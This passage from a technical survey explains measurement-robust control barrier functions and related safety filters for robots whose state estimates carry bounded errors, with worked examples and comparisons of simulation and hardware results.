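Dean and colleagues combine the two possibilities into one limit. An admissible command exists exactly when

ε < max{ ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ / 𝔏_Lgh , (L_f h(x̂) + α(h(x̂))) / (𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh) }.

The left-hand ratio is large when the input strongly affects the margin and that effect changes slowly with the state. The right-hand ratio is large when the machine is comfortably safe without any input. h is an MR-CBF only if at least one of the two ratios exceeds ε at each estimate that a safe state can produce.

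The robot on the track never reaches this limit. Its L_g h is constant, so 𝔏_Lgh = 0, the left-hand ratio is infinite, and reversing fast enough always satisfies the constraint. Near the post, the left-hand ratio is 0.5 − ε and the right-hand ratio is the estimated distance to the surface. At the surface the right-hand ratio is zero, so ε must be less than 0.5 − ε, which means below 0.25 metres, half the radius of the post.

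The robot may still have a safe option when the program has no solution. With ε = 0.3 and an estimated distance of 0.2 metres from the post, no command satisfies the constraint. But the direction away from the post at any possible true position is within about 25 degrees of the direction at the estimate, so driving directly away from the post's estimated position also increases the true distance. The Lipschitz margin rules out this manoeuvre because it allows for a larger change in direction than is geometrically possible.

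Two limits together can leave the filter with no allowed command, even if each alone would not. If the robot is on a track 0.6 metres long with a wall at each end, and ε = 0.4, then at a reading in the middle the wall ahead requires it to reverse at 0.1 m/s or more, and the wall behind requires it to advance at least that fast. Standing still would be safe, but it violates both constraints. The track must be at least 2ε long for any command to satisfy both. Dean and colleagues simulated a Segway with the same structure. One barrier function limited forward lean and another limited backward lean, so they derived a separate threshold for the pair.

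### How accurate must the sensor be at each true state?

The threshold depends on the estimate, but an engineer choosing a sensor wants to know how accurate it must be at each true state. Dean and colleagues therefore restate the condition in terms of x. Within the error bound, L_g h can change by at most 𝔏_Lgh ε between the two states, so

‖L_g h(x̂)‖ ≥ ‖L_g h(x)‖ − 𝔏_Lgh ε.

The filter needs the left-hand side to exceed 𝔏_Lgh ε. This is certain if ‖L_g h(x)‖ is greater than 2𝔏_Lgh ε. The same reasoning applies to the drift, so the restated condition is

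ε < ½ max{ ‖L_g h(x)‖ / 𝔏_Lgh , (L_f h(x) + α(h(x))) / (𝔏_Lfh + 𝔏_αh) }.

The factor of two appears because the error counts twice, once for the distance between the true state and the estimate, and once for the filter's margin around the estimate.

The restated condition is sufficient but not necessary. Around the post, ‖L_g h‖ equals 1 everywhere, so the filter loses nothing when the estimate differs from the true state. The condition still requires ε below 0.17 metres at the surface, although any ε below 0.25 would suffice. The advantage of the condition is that an engineer can use it to map the required accuracy before knowing which estimates the sensor will return. Dean and colleagues drew such a map for their Segway's pitch angle and pitch rate. The required accuracy can be lower deep inside the safe set than at a boundary where the input has little effect.

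### Why a valid barrier function may fail

Without input limits, an ordinary CBF requires the drift to be safe only where L_g h is zero. An MR-CBF requires this wherever ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ ≤ 𝔏_Lgh ε, which is usually a larger region, and the drift must be safe by a margin that also grows with ε. A valid CBF can therefore fail to be an MR-CBF because the drift is unsafe somewhere in the larger region or because it is safe by too small a margin.

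Tan, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *A Duality-Based Optimization Formulation of Safe Control Design with State Uncertainties*, give an example with a single state variable:

ẋ = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, with h(x) = 1 − x² and α(h) = h.

The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. At x = 1 the input has no effect, but the drift pushes the state inwards (L_f h = 0.205), so the ordinary condition holds for any input.

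Now let x̂ = 1 and ε = 0.05, so that the true state lies between 0.95 and 1.05. Over this interval, the Lipschitz constants of the drift term and of α(h(x)) are about 4.63 and 2.1. With zero input, the required margin is 0.05 × (4.63 + 2.1), or about 0.34, which exceeds the available 0.205. Because L_g h = 0 at the estimate, a nonzero command increases the required margin without adding to the available 0.205. No command satisfies the constraint, and with these constants the same is true for any ε above about 0.03.

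Tan and colleagues point out that u = 2 satisfies the ordinary condition at every state from 0.95 to 1.05, so a less cautious filter could find it. They call the measurement-robust method "overly conservative" and say the question of feasibility remains largely unanswered. Checking the threshold at every estimate that can occur does settle the question, but only for one barrier function with unlimited inputs. Rober and colleagues add that suitable functions become harder to find as the error grows. An engineer who cannot find one can add the slack variable from the relaxed program, but then loses the guarantee.

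### What input limits change

The derivation of the threshold places no limit on s. This is unrealistic near the threshold, because the required command grows without limit as ‖L_g h(x̂)‖ approaches 𝔏_Lgh ε. For an estimate on the surface of the post, the filter requires a retreat at 0.13 m/s when ε = 0.1 m, 0.6 m/s when ε = 0.2 m, and 3.1 m/s when ε = 0.24 m.

With an input limit, even the robot on the track has a largest tolerable ε. When the robot is at the wall, the reading may be as high as 2 + ε, and the filter then requires u ≤ −2ε. If the robot can reverse at no more than 1 m/s, it can meet this requirement for every possible reading only if ε is at most 0.5 metres.

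Machines with momentum have a harder problem, even with perfect measurements. A Segway's controller cannot set its velocity directly. To brake, it first has to drive the wheels forward so that the body tips backwards, which briefly takes the Segway closer to the limit. In some states inside C, the Segway is therefore still short of 2 metres, but no permitted torque can stop it in time. The filter has to keep the machine in a smaller set that is control invariant, meaning that some permitted controller can keep the machine in it indefinitely. Computing the largest such set is intractable for systems with many state variables.

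### Backup sets

The method of backup sets finds a smaller one by simulation. The designer first chooses a backup controller, a simple safe manoeuvre such as balancing upright on the spot, and a backup set C_B, a region inside C that the machine never leaves under this controller. C_B is usually small, so confining the machine to it would waste most of C. The method enlarges it as follows. From the current state, the filter simulates the backup controller for a fixed time T. If the predicted path stays in C throughout and ends in C_B, the current state belongs to a larger set C_I, from which rescue is possible. Writing φ_τ(x) for the predicted state after τ seconds, and h_B for the function that defines C_B,

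C_I = { x : h(φ_τ(x)) ≥ 0 for all τ from 0 to T, and h_B(φ_T(x)) ≥ 0 }.

For a cart that can brake at 1 m/s², the manoeuvre could be full braking, and C_B could be the set of states in which the cart is stopped short of the wall. Stopping from speed v takes v²/2 metres, so if T is long enough, C_I contains the states with x + v²/2 ≤ 2. At 1 m/s, the cart must start braking by x = 1.5 metres.

The filter sends the command closest to the nominal one that keeps a rescue possible, but does not normally carry out the rescue. It imposes a barrier condition on each predicted margin h(φ_τ(x)) and on the final h_B(φ_T(x)). It cannot check every time between 0 and T, so it checks a finite number and subtracts a small constant μ to cover the gaps. For a robot that moves along a track at up to 1 m/s, checks 0.1 seconds apart require a μ of 5 centimetres. With exact measurements and suitable rate functions,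 the backup controller supplies a permitted command at every state in C_I.

### Backup sets with an uncertain state

Cosner and colleagues made the method measurement-robust by treating every predicted margin as a barrier function of the current state. They start the simulation from x̂ and subtract the usual margin from each constraint, with constants computed for the predicted margins instead of h. These constants matter because a prediction can magnify an error. If the braking cart's estimated speed is 1 m/s but its actual speed is 1.2 m/s, it needs 0.72 metres to stop instead of the predicted 0.5. A position error only shifts the whole predicted path by the same amount.

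Their theorem states that a Lipschitz continuous controller satisfying all the tightened constraints keeps the true state in C_I. But it assumes that at every point of C_I some command satisfies them, and it places no limit on the size of that command. Backup sets were originally used because the backup controller always supplies a permitted command, but the tightened constraints remove that guarantee. At the edge of C_I, the backup command may satisfy an original constraint only with equality, and the added margin then excludes it. Cosner and colleagues leave feasibility for general systems to future work.

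Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) identify this gap in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* and also note that the 2021 method does not account for how state uncertainty affects its predictions. The Lipschitz constants do cover an error in the simulation's starting point. However, the simulated backup controller treats the simulated state as exact, while in a real rescue it would have to act on further estimates.

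Van Wijk and colleagues simulate the estimate forward and surround the predicted path with a tube that contains the true path. They require the whole tube to stay in C and its end to lie in C_B. They also require a backup controller that can keep the machine in C_B while acting on estimates. A safe command within the input limits then always exists, because the filter can switch to the backup controller whenever its optimisation has no solution.

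The price is a tube that can widen quickly with the prediction time. In the general formula its radius is

ε e^((𝔏_f + 𝔏_g ū)τ),

where 𝔏_f and 𝔏_g are the Lipschitz constants of f and g and ū is the largest backup command. Van Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impractical when the constants are large. One of their simulations is a cart whose position must stay between −2 and 2, with an initial error bound of 0.2 and a prediction time of 2 seconds. The general formula gives a final radius of 1.48, which would take up most of the safe interval. A sharper formula for linear systems gives 0.48. The filter respected both the position limit and the input limit in this simulation. In a second simulation, of a rotating spacecraft, an unprotected backup filter let the true rotation rate exceed its limit and the protected one did not. Van Wijk and colleagues did no hardware tests.

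### The Segway tests

Cosner and colleagues tested their filter on hardware, in what they describe as the first experimental demonstration of MR-CBFs. The task was to drive the Segway towards the 2-metre limit. The backup controller was a standard linear controller that balances the Segway upright, and the backup set was an estimated region from which the controller can do this. The set moved along the track with the Segway but could not extend past the limit. The prediction covered one second in 5-millisecond steps, and the researchers reduced the predicted margins to four barrier functions.

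In the simulation with a constant 0.4-metre error, the unprotected backup filter failed after 3 seconds, but the measurement-robust filter kept both the true state and the estimate inside the safe set.

The hardware test used a modified Ninebot Segway. An Intel RealSense T265 stereo tracking camera supplied the position, while wheel encoders and an inertial sensor supplied the speed, pitch angle and pitch rate. The researchers considered these last three accurate enough to focus on the position error. They compared the estimates with motion-capture data and chose ε = 0.4 metres as an upper bound on the error for every measurement. The filter ran at 250 hertz, with torque limited to 20 newton metres in either direction. The theorem assumes that commands can be any size, so it does not cover this torque limit.

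The unprotected filter failed after 6.7 seconds. In the protected run, the true and estimated positions both stayed within 2 metres. The outdoor runs had no motion capture, so the researchers treated the wheel-encoder position as the true position. They had found in short trials that it closely matched motion capture.

These results show that the program is fast enough for a real balancing machine and that the margin can prevent a failure that occurs without it. They provide little evidence of how often the margin works or how much performance it sacrifices. Cosner and colleagues report one straight-line manoeuvre at one speed, and plot one run per filter in simulation and one on hardware. They used a single value of ε, so the tests do not measure how stopping distance grows with the bound or at what value the Segway would have no admissible commands.

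## Can a filter use the same bound with less caution?

The measurement-robust constraint can rule out every command even when a safe one exists, because Lipschitz constants discard information. They depend on the steepest slope anywhere in a region, even if the functions are nearly flat around the current estimate. They also bound the drift and control terms separately, although both depend on the same unknown state.

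In what follows, the barrier condition is

a(x) + b(x)u ≥ 0,

where a(x) = L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) collects everything that does not depend on the command, and b(x) = L_g h(x) determines how the command changes the margin.

### What the Lipschitz constants discard

The scalar system from the previous section, ẋ = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u with h(x) = 1 − x², shows both losses. Its two terms are

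a(x) = −2x⁴ + 1.205x² + 1 and b(x) = 2x³ − 2x.

For ε = 0.05, the filter subtracts 0.34 at every estimate, plus 0.23 for each unit of command. These margins come from the steepest slopes between −1.05 and 1.05, which all occur at the ends of that range. The functions are much flatter in the middle. At x̂ = 0, a(x) is at a local minimum, so a small state error can only raise it, but the filter still subtracts the full margin and allows commands of only up to about 2.9 in either direction. Checking every state between −0.05 and 0.05 shows that commands of up to 10 would satisfy the condition.

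Ignoring how the terms are related matters more at the edge of the safe set. Tan and colleagues consider x̂ = 1 with a true state between 0.95 and 1.05, where the measurement-robust constraint has no solution. Using the exact range of a(x) instead of a Lipschitz bound barely helps, because the lowest value of a(x) in the interval is 0.31 below its value at the estimate, which is still more than the available 0.205.

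| True state x | a(x) | b(x) | a(x) + 2b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.459 | −0.185 | 0.088 |
| 1.00 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.205 |
| 1.05 | −0.103 | 0.215 | 0.328 |

If a filter treats a and b as independent unknowns, each with its own range, it has to allow for a = −0.103 combined with any b from −0.185 to 0.215. No command passes, because a positive command fails when b is −0.185, a negative one fails when b is 0.215, and u = 0 leaves −0.103, which is negative.

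But no state combines these worst cases. The value a = −0.103 occurs only at x = 1.05, where b is positive and a positive command helps. A positive command does the most harm at x = 0.95, where a is large enough to offset it. The command u = 2 satisfies the condition at both ends of the interval, and also everywhere between them because a(x) + 2b(x) rises steadily. Every command from about 0.48 to 2.47 also satisfies it throughout the interval. At this estimate, a single command can satisfy the condition at every possible state for errors of up to about 0.33, roughly ten times the error that the measurement-robust constraint tolerates.

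The states above 1 are outside the safe set. In their 2026 work on recursive barriers, Nanayakkara and colleagues exclude such states because a working filter keeps the true state from reaching them. At every remaining state, a(x) is at least 0.205 and u = 0 is enough. Tan and colleagues keep the unsafe states in, which makes the problem harder, but the resulting command also drives the system back if a disturbance has pushed it out of the safe set.

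### Tighter ranges from interval analysis

Interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, can recover the local information. Its simplest form is fast but tends to give ranges that are too wide. For x between 0.95 and 1.05, 2x³ lies between 1.71 and 2.32 and 2x lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so subtracting the ranges puts b(x) between −0.39 and 0.42. This range is twice as wide as the true one because the subtraction ignores that x is the same number in both terms.

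*Control Barrier Function Meets Interval Analysis* (Zhang, Walters and Xu, 2021) reduces this problem with interval Taylor models, each of which is a polynomial plus a guaranteed range for the remainder. Near x = 1, for example, b(x) is 4(x − 1) plus a remainder between 0 and 0.016, so b(x) lies between −0.20 and 0.216.

Their filter bounds the change in the whole expression a(x) + b(x)u, so it accounts for how the two terms change together. The bound also covers actuator errors and the distance the machine travels before the next update. (*Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) covers the time between updates with the same three Lipschitz constants as the measurement-robust filter.) The margin is a single number, so the constraint stays linear in u and the filter needs only a quadratic program. But the margin must cover every permitted command, not just the one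 the filter sends. In the scalar example, if u = 0 is permitted, the margin is at least 0.31 and the constraint again has no solution.

In two simulations of systems with two state variables, computing the margin took about 0.02 seconds per step, the same as the interval between updates. Zhang and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie quadcopter inside a virtual box, assuming an error bound of 0.02. They used a linear model, which reduced the computation to about 0.005 seconds. With the standard filter at 50 updates a second, the quadcopter left the box at a few points. With the protected filter, it stayed inside at both 50 and 100 updates a second.

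### How can a filter check every state exactly?

Tan and colleagues keep the link between the terms without fixing a margin in advance. Each possible state x gives a point with horizontal coordinate b(x) and vertical coordinate a(x). In the scalar example, these points trace a short curve from (−0.185, 0.459) to (0.215, −0.103). A command u is acceptable if the whole curve lies on or above the line a = −ub, and changing u tilts this line about the origin. A filter that treats a and b as independent replaces the curve with the smallest axis-aligned rectangle around it. That rectangle contains the point (0, −0.103), which is below the line for every u, so the filter finds no acceptable command.

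The set of points can have a complicated shape. Tan and colleagues prove that replacing it with its convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, leaves the acceptable commands unchanged. This is because the hull consists of weighted averages of the original points, and a linear inequality that holds at several points also holds at any weighted average of them. They also show that, when inputs are unlimited, an acceptable command exists if the hull contains no point with b = 0 and a ≤ 0. At such a point, the command has no effect and the drift alone does not satisfy the condition with any margin. In the example, the hull crosses b = 0 at values of a between 0.199 and 0.205, so it contains no such point.

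The hull still contains infinitely many points. When it is a polytope, linear programming duality replaces the requirement "for every point" with a search for a short proof. All points of the hull in the example satisfy

a + 1.4b ≥ 0.199 and b ≥ −0.185.

Adding 0.6 times the second inequality to the first gives a + 2b ≥ 0.088, which proves that u = 2 is acceptable.

To do this in general, write the faces of the polytope as Fη ≤ r, where η stacks b and a into one vector. Suppose the filter finds weights λ ≥ 0 with Fᵀλ = −(u, 1) and rᵀλ ≤ 0. Then every point of the polytope satisfies

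a + bu = (u, 1)·η = −λᵀFη ≥ −λᵀr ≥ 0.

Duality theory guarantees that such weights exist for every acceptable command. The filter can therefore look for the command and its proof together:

minimise ‖u − k_d(x̂)‖² over u and λ ≥ 0, subject to Fᵀλ = −(u, 1) and rᵀλ ≤ 0.

This is again a quadratic program, with one extra variable for each face. If the hull is an ellipsoid, the same reasoning gives a semidefinite program, a convex problem that usually takes longer to solve.

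In practice, hulls usually have curved edges, so the filter has to enclose them in a polytope or an ellipsoid. If the enclosing shape is too large, the filter rejects some acceptable commands but never accepts an unacceptable one. It has to compute a new shape for every estimate before choosing a command.

### The duality filter in simulation

Tan and colleagues first simulated a double integrator, a system whose input is its acceleration, with an error of up to δ in both position and velocity. They enclosed the hull in a polygon with sides facing 16 directions. Because all the functions were quadratic, they could calculate exactly how far the hull extends in each direction, which guaranteed that the polygon contained it. They ran the simulation from ten starting points for each of several error sizes. With the standard filter, the system left the safe set at every nonzero error size. The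 measurement-robust constraint had no solution for errors above 0.1, and below that it was much more cautious than the duality filter. The duality filter kept the system safe at every error size they tried.

They also simulated a Segway with limits on its pitch angle and pitch rate. The error always made the margin look larger than it was. At each step they sampled 1,000 possible states and fitted an ellipsoid around the resulting points. The true trajectory stayed in the safe set at every error level. Strictly, the guarantee does not cover this version, because the ellipsoid may miss points from states that were not sampled. Estimating Lipschitz constants from samples leaves a similar gap in the guarantee.

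### When no single command suits every state

The duality filter finds a suitable command whenever the enclosing shape permits one, but one may not exist. Nanayakkara and colleagues illustrate this with the system ẋ = x + u, whose state must stay between −1 and 1. The drift pushes the state away from zero on either side. With α(h) = h, a state of 0.6 requires a command of −0.07 or lower, and a state of −0.6 requires 0.07 or higher. If the estimate is zero and the error can reach 0.6, no command satisfies both requirements. For an estimate of zero, the largest tolerable error is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

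Near an obstacle, a filter may have a safe command available while the robot makes no progress. Consider again the robot that moves freely in a plane, now with a nominal command to drive straight at the post of radius 0.5 metres at 1 m/s. The robot's forward position is known exactly, but its sideways position is uncertain by 10 centimetres, and the estimate is 5 centimetres left of the line through the post's centre. The robot could therefore be directly in front of the post. To be safe in that case, its forward speed must not exceed its distance to the post, whatever its sideways speed. The acceptable command closest to the nominal one is to drive straight ahead at that maximum speed, so the robot slows as it approaches the post and stops there. A standard filter would treat the estimate as exact and steer left.

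Both examples concern a single moment. A set-based filter may also steer a system from states where it has a command to states where it has none. Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated the duality filter on a system with two state variables,

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − x₂ + u,

which had to stay outside an oval around the origin. With an error of up to 0.5 in each variable, several trajectories ended in a region where no command suited every possible state. No measurement-robust barrier function exists for this error either. Tan and colleagues had left open how to guarantee that a command will continue to exist.

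The difficulty arises because b(x) = 2x₂ − ½x₁ changes sign across a line through the middle of the oval. Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that if b(x) keeps the same sign throughout the safe set and inputs are unlimited, a suitable command always exists, because a large enough push in the right direction works for every state. They therefore add a second barrier function, b(x) − 0.1, which keeps the system where b(x) is at least 0.1. A positive push increases both this function and the original h, so one sufficiently large command satisfies both constraints. If the second function had the same sign problem, the designer could add a third, and so on. This process ends for some classes of system, such as those with constant g and polynomial h, but whether the resulting constraints are compatible depends on the sign of the final term.

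In simulation, trajectories with random errors of up to 0.5 avoided both the oval and the region without commands. However, the system may never cross the dividing line. The filter must also be set up for the correct side at the start, which may be unclear from a poor first estimate. The theory covers systems with one input and no input limits, so it does not directly apply to a robot steering around a post.

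### Taking the worst case of the drift only

Rober and colleagues designed two filters for obstacle avoidance that do not require one command to suit every possible steering direction. The drift-measurement-robust CBF, or DMR-CBF, uses the constraint

min a(s) + b(x̂)u ≥ 0,

where the minimum runs over every possible state s. It takes the worst case of everything that does not depend on the command, but it trusts the estimate about the effect of the command. Once the filter has found the minimum, the constraint is linear in u.

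For the robot 0.6 metres from the centre of the post, with α(h) = h, this filter sends a command of 0.11 m/s forwards and 0.07 m/s to the left. The robot therefore starts to move around the post instead of stopping in front of it. Whether this is safe depends on where the robot really is. Rober and colleagues split the true barrier condition into three parts:

a(x) + b(x)u = [min a(s) + b(x̂)u] + [a(x) − min a(s)] + [b(x) − b(x̂)]u.

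The first bracket cannot be negative because of the filter's constraint, nor can the second, by the definition of a minimum. Only the last part, the error in the assumed effect of the command, can be negative. If the robot is actually 5 centimetres to the right of the centre line, the three parts are 0, 0.002 and −0.012, so the condition fails by 0.010 m/s.

One small violation need not cause a collision, but here the violations continue. If the reading stays 10 centimetres too far left, the filter uses a steering direction that would be correct further from the post, and the robot cuts the corner. If we follow the equations forward, the robot ends up about 4 centimetres inside the post. The set-based filter would have kept the robot safe but stationary.

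Rober and colleagues therefore add a check after the filter has chosen its command. They compute

G(u) = b(x̂)u − min b(s)u,

the most that an error in b could cost for this particular command. If min a(s) + b(x̂)u is at least G(u), the barrier condition holds at every possible state. The check requires only one more minimisation, and if it succeeds throughout a run, the true state stays in the safe set.

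However, the check rarely helps when the filter is correcting a command. With a single constraint, the filter makes the smallest sufficient correction, which leaves min a(s) + b(x̂)u exactly at zero. The check can then succeed only if G(u) is zero. In the post example, G(u) is 0.012, and the check fails. It is more likely to succeed when the nominal command already satisfies the constraint with a margin. A failed check leaves the filter without a guarantee, but it does not prove danger, because the second bracket may make up the difference. Rober and colleagues do not report how often the check succeeded in their tests.

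### Learning the margin

Guarding against the worst-case drift may be more cautious than an actual trajectory requires, and finding that worst case takes time at every step. The neural measurement-robust CBF, or NMR-CBF, replaces the search with a small neural network. The network takes the estimate and the error bound of each state variable and outputs the margin to subtract from each constraint. Its last layer ensures that the margin is never negative. Because the error bound is an input, one network can work for any bound up to the largest used in training.

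Rober and colleagues train the network in two stages. They first teach it to imitate the DMR-CBF: they draw random estimates and error bounds, calculate how far a(x) could fall below its value at the estimate, and train the network to predict this amount. They then adjust the network on simulated runs, each with a constant error drawn at random within the bound. The simulation is differentiable, so they can calculate how a change in the network would alter the whole trajectory. The training penalises true states that come too close to an obstacle, departures from the nominal command, and large margins. The margin can therefore shrink wherever the simulated runs stay safe without it.

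This filter has no formal guarantee. The learned margin can be smaller than the one it replaces, and fine-tuning reduces it by design. Even a perfect imitation would have the same uncertainty as the DMR-CBF about the effect of the command. The training targets also come from a local search with several random restarts, which can miss the true worst case.

### A comparison in simulation

Rober and colleagues first compared the filters on a robot moving in a plane with its acceleration as the input. The robot had to pass an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 metres and reach a goal 2 metres beyond the obstacle's centre within 20 seconds. They ran each filter from 1,000 starting points at each of six error levels, with maximum position errors from 0 to 0.5 metres along each axis. The maximum velocity error was numerically half the maximum position error. The error stayed constant during each run.

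The other filters in the comparison were:

- the standard filter;
- R-CBF, whose margin grows with the size of the control term, at two fixed strengths;
- R-CBF-QP, from *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025), which adjusts those strengths during operation;
- the duality filter;
- the set-based filter from *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026), designed for systems with a single input.

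The DMR-CBF and the NMR-CBF had no collisions at any error level. R-CBF-QP had none up to 0.2 but failed increasingly often from 0.3. The stronger R-CBF was slow, especially when the error was small. The duality filter was often slow to get around the obstacle and sometimes ran out of time. GUARDIAN had many timeouts and some collisions because obstacle avoidance violates its assumption that one direction of control is safe for every possible state.

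The researchers then repeated the comparison on a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables and four inputs, leaving out GUARDIAN because its method cannot handle that many variables. Separate constraints covered the obstacle, the quadrotor's tilt and its altitude. These are the results at an error level of 0.3:

| Filter | Collisions | Timeouts | Average time to goal | Computation per step |
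|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 0% | 4.33 s | 0.01 ms |
| Standard CBF | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| R-CBF, strength 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| R-CBF, strength 1.0 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| R-CBF-QP | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Duality filter | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

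The duality filter was as safe as the two new ones, and its average flight was only about 2 percent longer than the DMR-CBF's. Its larger disadvantages were that 20 flights did not reach the goal and that it was slow to compute. At 45 milliseconds per step, it can update about 22 times a second, compared with about 440 for the DMR-CBF and 1,750 for the NMR-CBF. It took only 2.73 milliseconds for the robot moving in two dimensions, so its computing time rose steeply with the size of the problem.

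No collisions in 1,000 flights is good evidence that the collision rate under these conditions is below about 0.3 percent. This is consistent with the example of the robot that cuts into the post. That robot's input was its velocity, so all the uncertainty about direction was in the control term, which the DMR-CBF does not protect. When the input is an acceleration, the current velocity is part of the state and its effect on the margin appears in the drift, so the worst-case search covers much of the uncertainty about the machine's direction of travel. This probably helps explain the good results and suggests they may not carry over to machines that respond almost immediately to velocity commands.

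The simulated errors also matched those used to train the NMR-CBF, as both were constant offsets drawn uniformly from within the bound. The results therefore do not show how the learned margin performs under errors that jump, oscillate, or change in response to the machine's movement. This concern does not apply to the DMR-CBF, which does not depend on training data.

Neither comparison included the original measurement-robust filter, so they do not show how much the new filters improve on it. The evidence for that comes from smaller tests, namely Tan and colleagues' double integrator and a simulation in *GUARDIAN* with one state variable. In the second, the measurement-robust filter was more cautious than GUARDIAN when the sensor disturbance was 0.1, and its optimisation failed when the disturbance was 0.2.

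### Ten runs with a quadruped

The NMR-CBF was the filter that avoided both obstacles in all ten runs with the Unitree Go2, the four-legged robot from the first section. Rober and colleagues modelled the robot as a double integrator in the plane and spaced the starting positions evenly across the track. The robot estimated its position from its motor encoders and an inertial sensor. A motion-capture system set the initial position and recorded the true path, but did not correct the estimate during the run.

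The researchers set the error bound to cover both the drift of up to 18 percent and the 15-centimetre sideways offset, and increased the bound as the robot walked. The filter therefore kept the estimated position further from the second obstacle than from the first. This test was more demanding than the simulations because part of the error changed during each run.

The standard filter allowed a collision in three of its ten trials, and the other filter allowed none. If both filters were equally likely to allow a collision, all three would still fall in the standard filter's trials about one time in ten. The recorded paths are therefore better evidence than the count, because they show that the collisions resulted from the drift and the offset. In every trial, the researchers chose the bound knowing the errors it had to cover.

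## Where does the bound come from when an observer estimates the state?

The filters described so far take the error bound ε as given. For their Segway, Cosner and colleagues chose it by comparing estimates with motion-capture data. With an observer, a designer can instead calculate a bound by writing an equation for the estimation error and solving it. The calculation needs the rate at which the observer corrects its errors and bounds on the initial error, noise and disturbances.

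### A bound that shrinks over time

Suppose that slopes and wheel slip can change the velocity of the robot on the track by up to d̄ = 0.1 m/s, so that ẋ = u + d. A sensor reads y = x + v, where the noise v is never larger than v̄ = 0.05 metres. The observer moves its estimate at the commanded velocity and also pulls it towards the reading:

dx̂/dt = u + l(y − x̂).

The gain l sets the strength of the pull. Subtracting the robot's own equation of motion gives the equation for the error e = x̂ − x:

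ė = −le + lv − d.

The first term shrinks the error at the rate l, while noise and disturbances keep renewing it. If the initial error is at most ε₀, the solution satisfies

|e(t)| ≤ ε₀e^(−lt) + (v̄ + d̄/l)(1 − e^(−lt)).

For ε₀ = 0.4 metres and l = 2 per second, the bound is ε(t) = 0.1 + 0.3e^(−2t):

| Time | Error bound |
|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.40 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.21 m |
| 1 s | 0.14 m |
| 2 s | 0.11 m |
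| Long run | 0.10 m |

Sensor noise and disturbances each contribute 5 centimetres to the floor of 10 centimetres. A larger observer gain would reduce the contribution from disturbances but not from sensor noise, because readings that are always 5 centimetres too high are identical to correct readings from a robot 5 centimetres further on.

The measurement-robust filter can use the current value of ε(t) because its derivation compares the true state and the estimate at a single instant. It must also subtract 0.1 m/s for the disturbance, which moves the robot as well as adding error to the estimate. With α(h) = h, the filter's total margin falls from 0.5 to 0.2 m/s as the observer settles.

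Many machines measure position but not speed. For a linear system ẋ = Ax + Bu with measurements y = Mx + v, van Wijk and colleagues give the bound

ε(t) = ε₀‖e^(Λt)‖ + v̄ ∫₀ᵗ ‖e^(Λs)L‖ ds, where Λ = A − LM.

The matrix L holds the observer's gains, and e^(Λt) describes how an initial error evolves over t seconds. The simulated cart has ε₀ = 0.2, v̄ = 0.02 and a gain of 2 for both position and speed. The bound first rises to about 0.22, because an error in speed becomes an error in position before the observer can correct it. It then falls to 0.10 after two seconds and levels off at 0.042.

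Gains that made the observer converge ten times faster would also raise the largest speed error that the noise can cause from 0.027 to 0.27. The observer estimates speed from changes in position readings, and the same noise causes a larger speed error when those changes are measured over a shorter time.

### Two ways to use the bound

Agrawal and Panagou give a filter design for each of two classes of observer. Both designs can be used when a single measurement does not determine the whole state.

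The first design requires an input-to-state stable observer, such as the robot's. The error of such an observer is at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on the initial error and decays to zero, and one that depends only on the size of the noise and disturbances. The filter keeps the estimate in the smaller set where h(x̂) ≥ 𝔏_h ε(t). Since h(x) and h(x̂) differ by at most 𝔏_h ε(t), the true state is in C.

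To keep the estimate there, the filter uses the observer's own equation of motion, dx̂/dt = p(x̂, y) + q(x̂, y)u. The constraint is

∇h(x̂)·(p + qu) ≥ −α(h(x̂) − 𝔏_h ε(t)) + 𝔏_h ε̇(t).

By the theorem, any Lipschitz continuous controller satisfying this constraint keeps the true state in C if the estimate starts in the smaller set and the initial error is within its bound. The function ε(t) must never increase, so for the cart it would have to start at 0.22 or more instead of 0.20.

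For the robot on the track, the constraint becomes

u ≤ 2 − x̂ − ε(t) − ε̇(t) − 2(y − x̂).

If a reading is 10 centimetres above the estimate, the observer moves the estimate towards the wall at 0.2 m/s, so the filter lowers the speed limit by 0.2 m/s. The term −ε̇(t) is positive and raises the limit, because the forbidden strip in front of the wall is narrowing. The disturbance needs no separate allowance, since ε(t) already includes its effect.

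When α(h) = γh, the filter can drop ε(t) from the constraint if the bound shrinks fast enough that ε̇ ≤ −γε. Agrawal and Panagou connect this with the engineering rule that an observer should converge faster than the controller. This works only without a noise floor, because ε stops shrinking once it reaches that floor.

The second design accepts any bounded-error observer, which supplies a set that always contains the true state. The set may be a box, an ellipsoid or another shape, and it may grow. Like other set-based filters, this one needs a single command that suits every state in the set, here with an allowance for the worst disturbance. To find one with a quadratic program, the designer supplies a lower bound a_min on everything that does not depend on the command, and a range from bᵢ⁻ to bᵢ⁺ for the effect of each input on the margin. The constraint is

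a_min + Σᵢ min(bᵢ⁻uᵢ, bᵢ⁺uᵢ) ≥ 0.

Both ends of each range must have the same sign, so that it is clear which direction of each input helps. If inputs are also unlimited, a solution always exists. Agrawal and Panagou prove that the resulting controller is Lipschitz continuous, a property that Dean and colleagues left open for their cone program. The sign condition excludes cases such as Tan and colleagues' scalar example.

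In a simulation of a double integrator with only its position measured, an ordinary safety filter applied to the estimated state let the true state leave the safe set. Both new designs prevented this. Neither was always less conservative than the other, and Agrawal and Panagou leave open what determines which one is less conservative in a given case.

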